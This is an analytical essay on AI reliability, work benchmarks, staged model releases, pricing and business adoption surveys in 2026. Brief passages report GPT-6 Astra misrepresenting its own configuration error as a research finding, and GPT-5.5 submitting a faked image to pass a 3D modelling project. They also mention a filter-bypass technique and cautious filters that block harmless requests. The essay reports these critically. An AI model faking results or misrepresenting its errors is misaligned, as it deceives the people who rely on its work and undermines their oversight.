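Errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. For a 20-step task, that probability is 36% if the model gets each step right 95% of the time, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%.

Small gains in reliability can therefore decide whether a task is worth handing to an AI. Suppose the task takes an employee an hour. Checking the AI's version takes half an hour and catches any mistake. If there is one, the employee does the task from scratch. An uncaught mistake takes ten hours to fix. The table shows the average staff time per task, excluding the price of the AI.

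| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Employee does the task | AI does it, employee checks | AI does it, nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60 minutes | 68 minutes | 385 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 60 minutes | 41 minutes | 109 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 60 minutes | 31 minutes | 12 minutes |

If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, the employee is better off without it. At 99%, handing the task over and checking the result cuts the time needed by about a third. At 99.9%, it is better to skip the check, and the saving rises to 80%. The AI becomes worth using at 96.6% a step, and checking stops being worthwhile at 99.7%. A model can improve for a year below 96.6% without anybody having a reason to use it for this task, and then become worth using after one more modest improvement.

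The thresholds depend on how serious mistakes are. If an uncaught mistake wasted 100 hours, as it easily could in a hospital, checking would be worthwhile until the AI got about 99.97% of steps right. So one organisation can be right to automate a task while another is right not to, even if both use the same model.

In a test by Hong and colleagues at Epoch, the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for a human employee. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work had a person submitted it. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues dropped chart-making from the test and Epoch partly automated it. Hong (2026) retested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six results met the standard for employees.

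The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, but real errors are often related. Suppose a model gets every step right in 19 tasks out of 20 and every step wrong in the twentieth. It averages 95% accuracy per step and completes 95% of the tasks, whereas the formula predicts 36% for tasks of 20 steps. If people can tell in advance which task the model will fail, they can safely hand over the rest.

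One error can also cause the next. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone reading only the conclusion would have been unlikely to notice the first error.

A model is more likely to complete a long task if it can correct its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but catches and repairs four-fifths of those mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99%, which raises its success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 82%. This improvement depends on the model detecting its mistakes. That is easy when a program crashes, but Fable did not detect that its literature course was dull.

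### Using a computer and acting in the world

A model that writes text well may still be poor at acting step by step in a setting that responds to it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. People could solve all of them, but R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves.

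Those results make it risky to treat any current weakness as permanent. They also show how much a model's ability depends on the software around it. A firm that built the cheaper connection to the same model could easily have concluded that the model was unreliable at this kind of task.

Physical tasks are harder for AI to practise. A computer can attempt a proof a million times overnight, but a robot learning to lift people needs a body, time and a person to lift. Simulated practice helps only to the extent that it resembles lifting a real patient in a real bedroom. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks, but this comparison covers only what people do at a computer. Mollick adds that in most jobs such work is one task among many, and how far the other tasks limit the total gain is a question for economics.

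### Tests built from paid work

Whole freelance projects combine most of these difficulties. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 such projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, that clients had paid professionals to complete. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives mid-2026 rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

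新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press account, explains that part of the rise came from better set-ups. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The account gives Fable a slightly higher score, 16.1%, which covers only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

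The projects in the index take professionals a median of 11.5 hours. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that length was a poor guide to which of the index's projects AI could do. The number of hours is only a rough measure of how many steps can go wrong, and a model that can complete long programming tasks may still fail at a short job in unfamiliar design software.

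The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. If AI cannot yet judge such work, developers cannot cheaply generate millions of scores for it, as they did to make models so good at mathematics.

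Fable 5 scores 65% on Mercor's version of GDPval but 16% on the Remote Labor Index, although both use real kinds of paid work. The index requires complete commissioned projects, across 72 file types, and gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough. Neither score measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do, because neither set of tasks is a random sample of that work.

The newest of these tests was designed to be harder. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes its 206 tasks, which come from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored 12% when the test came out on 1 November 2026, and by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. The scores would be higher if safety filters did not sometimes block the models from attempting biology and cybersecurity tasks.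 Kan and colleagues left out industries such as government and real estate, reasoning that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2.

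## Who can use the strongest models, and when

Nearly all of these tests measured models that anyone could pay to use. A developer's own staff get a new model earlier, often by months, and most other people use weaker models.

### From training to general use

A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. The table shows the usual stages between the end of training and general use, with examples from 2026.

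| Stage | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Claude Mythos Preview, from 24 February |
| Safety testing | Staff, government agencies and outside testers | Claude Fable 5, in the weeks before 9 June |
| Restricted release | Organisations that the developer or a government has approved | Claude Mythos Preview, from 7 April |
| General release | Anyone who can pay | Claude Fable 5, from 9 June |
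| Cheap or downloadable versions | Almost anyone | GPT-5.6 Luna, from July |

The stages overlap, since staff usually keep using a model while others test it. A model can also return to an earlier stage, as Fable 5 did three days after its release. Only open-weight models cannot be recalled, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it.

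### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos for six weeks before the public could read about it, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures blog. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that day that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

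On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools of this kind, so the programme had reached perhaps one in a thousand of them. Quartz (2026) reports that a small group also used Mythos Preview without authorisation on the day it was announced.

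In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released one to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a single model in two versions. In Fable 5, the public version, filters pass questions on cybersecurity and some other topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of these filters and went only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Both versions cost the same, so access depended on who the customer was.

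On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. To comply, the company switched both off for every customer. The government appeared to be worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's filters. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

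OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It wanted to release GPT-5.6 broadly, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government lifted the limits in early July after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

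On 30 November, Anthropic announced two delays that headlines tended to merge. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company may extend this delay if its progress on safety and security is too slow (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). During the release pause, staff can still use finished models that the public cannot. The training delay affects everyone equally because the next model does not exist yet.

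### What the newest model costs

Developers charge business customers by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. Suppose a task requires a model to read 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and write 20,000.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $5 |
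| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $1 |

The price per token of the best Claude model on general sale doubled in June, when Fable 5 overtook Opus 4.8. The difference in total cost depends on the task, because models also differ in how many tokens they use, as The Decoder points out. If Fable 5 needs half as many tokens as Opus 4.8 for a task, the task costs the same with either model.

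A paid subscription did not guarantee access to Fable 5. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge separately for it after that until the company had enough computing capacity. The great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so they are limited to the models a company can afford to offer for free.

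### The falling price of a given capability

The best model remains expensive, but the cost of matching an older model falls fast. Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that this cost had fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, it drops to about 8% of its original level in a year. The prices of electricity, batteries, computing and DNA sequencing never fell that fast.

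In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. At the more typical rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

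Such a rate changes what it means for a task to be too expensive. If AI can do a task today at cost C, and the cost falls 13-fold a year, it will reach a price P after

t = ln(C / P) / ln(13) years.

The table applies this to a task for which a firm would pay $5. The right-hand column uses a much slower rate, 3.2-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites that figure from earlier research on a mathematics competition, along with other estimates of up to 1,000-fold.

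| Cost of using AI today | Wait at 13-fold a year | Wait at 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 11 months | 24 months |
| $500 | 22 months | 47 months |
| $5,000 | 32 months | 71 months |

At the faster rate, a task that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in under two years. So a high cost in 2026 is a poor reason to rule out a use of AI for 2030. A better test is whether any model can do the task at any price, since the calculation applies only if one can.

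There are two reasons to expect less than this in an ordinary office. First, all five benchmarks are in subjects where a computer can check the answers, which developers have found the easiest to train models in. Cheaper models might take longer to match the best ones at tasks such as designing a clear chart. Second, the price of the model is only part of the cost. If an employee must spend ten minutes checking each result, the total can't fall below the cost of that time.

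### Scarce and nearly free at once

At Luna's price, a dollar buys 2,500 answers to GPQA questions, of a quality that was expensive at the start of 2025. But a security team can't buy access to Mythos 5 at any price unless Anthropic approves.

AI capabilities get cheaper as they age because developers learn to reproduce them in smaller models, chips improve, and several companies come to sell nearly the same thing. At first, a capability has only one or two sellers, who have not yet learned to run it cheaply and may fear that some customers would misuse it. They are also short of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, even though the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Developers also need these chips to train their next models and to serve their own staff.

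Any one model is seldom scarce for long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced in September that Fable 5.1, a better model than Fable 5, would cost about 25% less for typical work. But by the time a capability becomes cheap, there is usually a newer, more expensive one, so people who can only afford cheap models stay behind even as their models improve.

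### How far behind the downloadable models are

Estimates of the lag mostly fall between six months and a year, though they do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so his estimate is also a rough guide to the open-weight lag.

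Both figures probably understate how far the followers lag. Epoch's measures include public benchmarks, and the drop in scores on Mercor's private tasks suggests that models can do much better on public tests than on similar unseen work. Amodei gave no method, and he runs a company that wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Both figures also appear to compare released models. If a developer's staff have a model for 15 weeks before the public gets it, roughly as happened with the Mythos class, a downloadable model nine months behind the public frontier is about a year behind what those staff use.

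The lag also limits how long a restricted release can be effective. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If one of those companies publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough hardware will be able to use that capability, whether or not they are on a list of approved users.

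### Chips and export rules

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which affects how Chinese models are trained and how many people they can serve. A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that it had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gives an idea of the gap between the biggest sites, but doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total capacity.

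Some restricted chips still reach China. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A chip shortage in China could also slow the supply of downloadable models for users in countries that the restrictions do not target. A firm in Brazil can run a Chinese model on any chips it can buy, but only if a Chinese developer had enough chips to train the model first.

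### What outsiders cannot see

Most people who judge AI from outside, including academics, journalists and forecasters, can test only released models. Someone who had tried every public model in March 2026 could not have known what Mythos could do. Even after June, anyone testing Fable 5 on cybersecurity was partly testing Opus 4.8, because of the filters. Public estimates of capability therefore tend to lag behind what developers see, by an amount that depends on release decisions as well as technical progress.

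Outsiders can also overestimate an unreleased model, because they can't check rumours about it. Nolan reports that in late November AI insiders were repeating a rumour that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic did not confirm it, and some experts thought it overblown.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a release can make the world less safe if the developer keeps using the model to build its successor. The public and governments then have less time to understand what is coming, and only a few people can use the strongest AI. The post also argues that releasing the model only to selected partners loses most of the benefit of a public release. But an early release helps attackers, and it helps rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. The author considers the help to rivals perhaps the biggest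 drawback, but guesses, without much confidence, that the benefits of release outweigh it.

By that reasoning, of Anthropic's November measures, the release pause widens the gap between what staff and the public can use, while the training delay limits it. A trial rule also limits the gap by making the company wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for a legal requirement for embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could tell governments about a model before its release, but a forecaster who relies on public tests would learn of it sooner only if the evaluators published their findings.

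## How firms and their workers take up AI

Most American firms could buy a strong AI model in 2026, but by the autumn only about a quarter reported using any AI in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides its sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys each group once every 12 weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, it added questions about which parts of the business used AI and what workers did with it. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%.

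### Which firms use AI, and for what

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the replies in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that about 18% of firms had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks. When each firm is weighted by its number of workers, the rate rises to 32%, because large firms use AI more and employ most of the workforce.

The table shows how much the weighting matters. The shares of firms and jobs are from a Federal Reserve note, Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The rates of AI use are averages of six Census surveys up to 4 October 2026, which Willison charted.

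| Workers in the firm | Share of US firms | Share of US jobs | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 27% | 21–24% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 8% | 28% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56% | 41% |

If every firm counts once, these rates average out at about 23%. If every job counts once, the average is about 34%.

The smallest firms, those with one to four workers, were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine. Allen cites research finding that younger firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI.

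AI use varies at least as much by industry as by firm size. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI in spring 2026, compared with 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

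Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. Sales and marketing was the most common function (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. These percentages count every firm equally, so they mostly describe small businesses, and a firm of five people may not have many more than three functions.

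Workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and firms sometimes adopt AI that their workers do not use for their tasks. An estate agent might tidy up letters with a free chatbot, for example, while a shop might use software that sets prices automatically. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Workers were therefore using AI in at least 5% of firms that had not adopted it in any function. The true share must be higher, because the 18% includes some firms whose workers did not use AI for their tasks. Where workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, the most common task was writing and editing (85%), ahead of searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

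The share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's table of the Census results.

### Two changes of wording

The Census Bureau's figures on firms' AI use from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable, because the Bureau widened its question that month from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. Goldschlag, an economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group, contrasts the 10% of firms that reported using AI in September 2025, under the old wording, with the 17.3% that did in November under the new one. A government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so there are no readings from just before the change.

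The new wording affected some industries much more than others. By Allen's figures, the rate in professional services rose by 10.6 percentage points, from about 23% to 33%. In manufacturing it rose by 7.5 points but more than doubled, from under 5% to about 12%. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements would correctly have answered no to the old question but yes to the new one. Anyone who joins the two series would see a boom in manufacturing caused mostly by the change in wording.

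The old series had also caused a false, or at least premature, alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo used it to chart an apparent fall in AI use among the largest companies. In the new series, use in the same size class rose from about 30% to 41% between February and October 2026.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, and gives different examples. The overall rate was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the second, so the change does not seem to have confused many people, though two surveys are limited evidence.

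### Why three surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

At the end of 2025, three respectable surveys of the United States put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. Allen's note compares them.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses each time | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Share of firms | 18% |
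| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI used for one's job | Share of workers | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 senior executives | Any of seven kinds of technology, including robotics and machine learning | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

A company with 10,000 workers, 3,000 of whom use a chatbot, would add one adopter to the first measure, 3,000 to the second and 10,000 to the third.

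Allen thinks the most important cause of the differences is who is in each sample and how they are counted. Firms with at least 250 workers make up 27% of the executives' survey but only 2% of the Census sample. A month later, Bonney and colleagues published an employment-weighted rate that can be used to check this explanation. Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' survey. Counting only large language models lowers the executives' figure from 78% to 54%, which accounts for another 24 points and leaves 22 unexplained. This split is rough because the Census question also mentions machine learning as an example of AI.

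Some of the remaining gap could come from what respondents know. About one in ten Census respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI, and others may answer no because they have not heard that it does or because they disregard trivial uses. Executives, by contrast, may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI. Allen mentions all these possibilities, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

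A comparison with the survey of individuals also suggests that the Census misses a lot of AI use. In the Census survey, 41% of employment was at firms where at least some workers used AI for their tasks. In the survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used it. Both can be right only if every worker at those firms used AI and nobody at any other firm did, which is implausible. The surveys are not fully comparable, because the Census leaves out government employees and the survey of individuals does not limit its main question to two weeks. But even the share of individuals who had used AI in the past week was 35%, which would still require almost everyone at those firms to be a user. As the technology news site TechInformed points out, the Census figures on worker use come from firms, not from workers. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the person who fills in the form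 often does not know which colleagues use AI.

Allen doubts that such hidden use is still a major cause of the differences between surveys, because executives now report high rates of adoption. That is a good argument about the executives' survey, but Census respondents may be less well informed.

Later surveys still give different figures for how many workers use AI. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey of individuals, put use at work at 40.5% in August 2026. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) had reported 45.2% in May, so use was back to its level of the previous November. A fall of almost five points is large for a survey of this size, and it could reflect summer holidays, a change in who answered or a real decline. Also in August, CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported a Census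 Bureau figure of about 55% of workers. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, based on polling by Gallup and two non-profit organisations.

Measures of AI adoption by companies vary just as much. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that this measure leaves out free tools and AI built into other software, and the sample covers only businesses in Ramp's records, not all American businesses. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

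Allen recommends using the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI, the survey of individuals for the share of workers who do, and the executives' survey for an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI through their firm. None of the three headline figures measures how much people use AI. According to the Harvard tracker, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026. Since 40.5% of workers used it, the average user spent about 13% of their working hours on it, or about five hours of a 40-hour week.

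AI use also varies widely among people in the same job. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations. A firm in the Census count may thus have one worker who uses AI often and several in the same job who have never tried it.

### From interest to use in a large firm

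A self-employed programmer can start using an AI coding tool within minutes, while a large company may need months. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave his account of why customers do not buy faster. He heads Anthropic, so this is a seller's view.

The purchase first has to go through the legal department, which will ask what the supplier may do with the company's data and who is liable for mistakes. It also has to pass security and compliance checks, which are harder for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot needs only the text that someone pastes into it, whereas a coding agent has to read the company's code, change it and run programs, so someone has to decide which systems it may access.

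Then the leadership has to approve the budget. Amodei gave the example of a company with 3,000 developers that is considering spending $50 million, or almost $17,000 per developer. Senior managers far removed from the technology have to understand why it is worth that much, and then explain it to people two levels below them. Finally, the company has to set up accounts, train everyone, correct wrong permissions and rewrite older software that does not work with the new tool. Amodei remarked that the model can do the rewriting, but that someone still has to instruct it to do so.

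If five such steps take six weeks each and each can begin only after the previous one is finished, the process takes seven months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by the end of November, so a company that reviews each model separately might never finish reviewing a model before a newer one replaces it. Amodei said some customers now take shortcuts in their usual procurement process, and large companies are adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, much faster than they usually adopt new technology. Individual developers and start-ups are still many months ahead of large companies.

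His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that paperwork explains much of the delay. Hiring a person is also slow, risky and full of legal obligations, he argued, yet companies do it all the time because people are useful. He added that an AI system can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and that a company needs to check only one copy of it. If firms still prefer to hire people, he concluded, the models probably cannot do the job yet. Amodei agreed that the models were not yet that good but maintained that the delays were also real.

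Both are probably right, but about different uses of AI. When a company lets its staff use a chatbot, legal and security reviews may well be the main obstacle, because the company isn't comparing the chatbot with a new employee. When a company wants AI to take over a whole job, the weaknesses that Epoch AI found when it tried to automate its own office work matter more. Amodei also has a commercial reason to blame customers' procedures rather than the product his company sells.

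The Census results do not necessarily contradict him, although the largest firms have the highest adoption rates. A firm counts as an adopter as soon as one department uses AI, and a large firm has more departments in which that could happen. AI suppliers' records are more informative than surveys about how far use spreads within a firm afterwards.

### What ChatGPT's business customers do with it

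OpenAI can see how its customers use its products. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise is a version of the chatbot that a company manages centrally for its staff. The researchers were all employees or paid contractors of OpenAI.

To find out which firms adopted first, they compared 417 American public companies that used the product with 11,784 that they could not match to an account. The adopters were much larger, with a median of 2,934 workers and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 workers and $210 million for non-adopters. Companies in the top 5% by revenue in their industry were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. Adopters also tended to have higher revenue per worker and, among otherwise similar companies, less machinery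 and property per worker.

In one study, companies that had spent heavily on management, sales and administration up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to adopt it later. The study uses this spending as a rough measure of how well organised a company is. The result fits the idea that firms need certain capabilities before AI is useful to them, but the estimated link halves and is no longer statistically significant when technology and research-intensive industries are excluded.

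Among companies that adopted ChatGPT, larger ones used it less per employee. This supports Amodei's account better than the Census figures do, because it suggests that large firms start quickly but spread the tool slowly through their workforce. It could also mean that large firms employ a larger share of people whose work involves little text.

Total use, measured by the amount of text ChatGPT wrote for these customers, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If use in June is set at 1, total use rose by 6 and existing customers' use rose by about 3, which is about half of the growth. An adoption rate would not include that half, because those organisations had already adopted.

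Chatterji and colleagues examined 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each had adopted AI. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical workers made up only 11% of weekly users, and executives, founders and partners made up 9%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer than average.

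An automated system sorted 8.7 million of the messages by task. In a given week, more than half of users wrote documentation or other technical text, and nearly half did technical digital work such as programming. Finance staff asked about tax and marketing staff asked about sales, but writing, communication and technical work were common in every industry.

This is compatible with the Census finding that most adopters use AI in three or fewer functions, although it looks broader. The Census covers mostly small firms and measures use by business function, while the ChatGPT study covers mostly larger organisations and counts anything a worker tries. For example, it counts a worker's single question to a chatbot about employment law, even if the legal department has not adopted AI.

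The study has important gaps. It covers a single product, so a company that it counts as a non-adopter may rely on Claude or Gemini, and it leaves out staff with personal accounts. It reports the share of users who are engineers, but it cannot show how widely engineers use the product, because OpenAI does not know how many engineers each customer employs. It also cannot show whether the work got better, since a worker who sends many messages may be getting a lot done or may be struggling to get a usable answer.

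### Whether people get better at using it

For the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The experienced users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. They also brought it harder tasks, judging by the years of schooling needed to understand their prompts, and were more inclined to refine an answer over several rounds rather than hand over the whole task.

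Experienced users' conversations with Claude were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those of less experienced users. Experienced users might choose tasks that Claude does well, so Anthropic compared people who asked for the same narrow kind of task, such as a financial analysis of a particular company. The difference shrank to about 3 points, and was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

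This could happen because people learn by using AI, but it could also happen if nobody learned anything. Suppose 100 people sign up, 50 of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and 50 in only 40%. Together they succeed 60% of the time. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the remaining 75 people succeed 67% of the time, although no one has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that people who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. A second weakness is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

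### AI companies as the upper extreme

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own products. Most of the obstacles that slow other firms hardly exist at Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 90% of the code by September 2026. Anthropic does not have to negotiate with a supplier, its staff can use new models before the public can, and much of its work is programming, which AI does unusually well.

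The percentage of code written by AI overstates its share of software engineers' work. Amodei had already said in February that AI wrote 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, and he called this "a very weak criterion". He described further stages in which AI might write all of the code, then do 90% of everything software engineers do, including testing and setting up computers, and then do all of it. Even then, engineers might move on to managing the AI's work, so a fall in demand for engineers would be a separate stage. Patel made a similar point with compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Compilers write all of those instructions, but no one concludes that they do all of the programming.

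Amodei himself guessed that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by only 15 to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel objected that the developers in METR's 2025 trial had also believed AI made them faster when it had slowed them down. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it sees the results in new models every few months. But new models also depend on how many chips and researchers the company has, so their arrival is weak evidence of what the coding tools contribute. The share of code that Claude writes will also be a poor measure of later improvements, because it can hardly rise further.

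### Whether an early start lasts

If experience makes people better at using AI, firms that start early could stay ahead. Amodei expects something like this among AI developers, where he says a company with a better coding model builds its next model faster, so its lead grows. The ChatGPT study shows that use keeps deepening long after a firm adopts, which gives early adopters more practice. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with better commercial results used AI in more parts of the business, though success may well have come first and paid for the AI.

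Patel pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had kept overtaking one another every few months, which is evidence against a large and lasting advantage from having the best coding model. Amodei replied that a speed-up of 5% had been too small to notice and that the effect was only beginning to matter. That may be true, but it means the snowballing advantage was still mostly a prediction in February.

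The ChatGPT data also hint that late adopters can catch up. In early 2026, use accelerated among all customers at the same time, regardless of when they had started. If accumulated experience had been the main cause, organisations that started earlier should have accelerated earlier. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers broadly, and a better product is an obvious candidate. A firm that waits gets that improvement without having paid for the worse versions, and prices keep falling while it waits.

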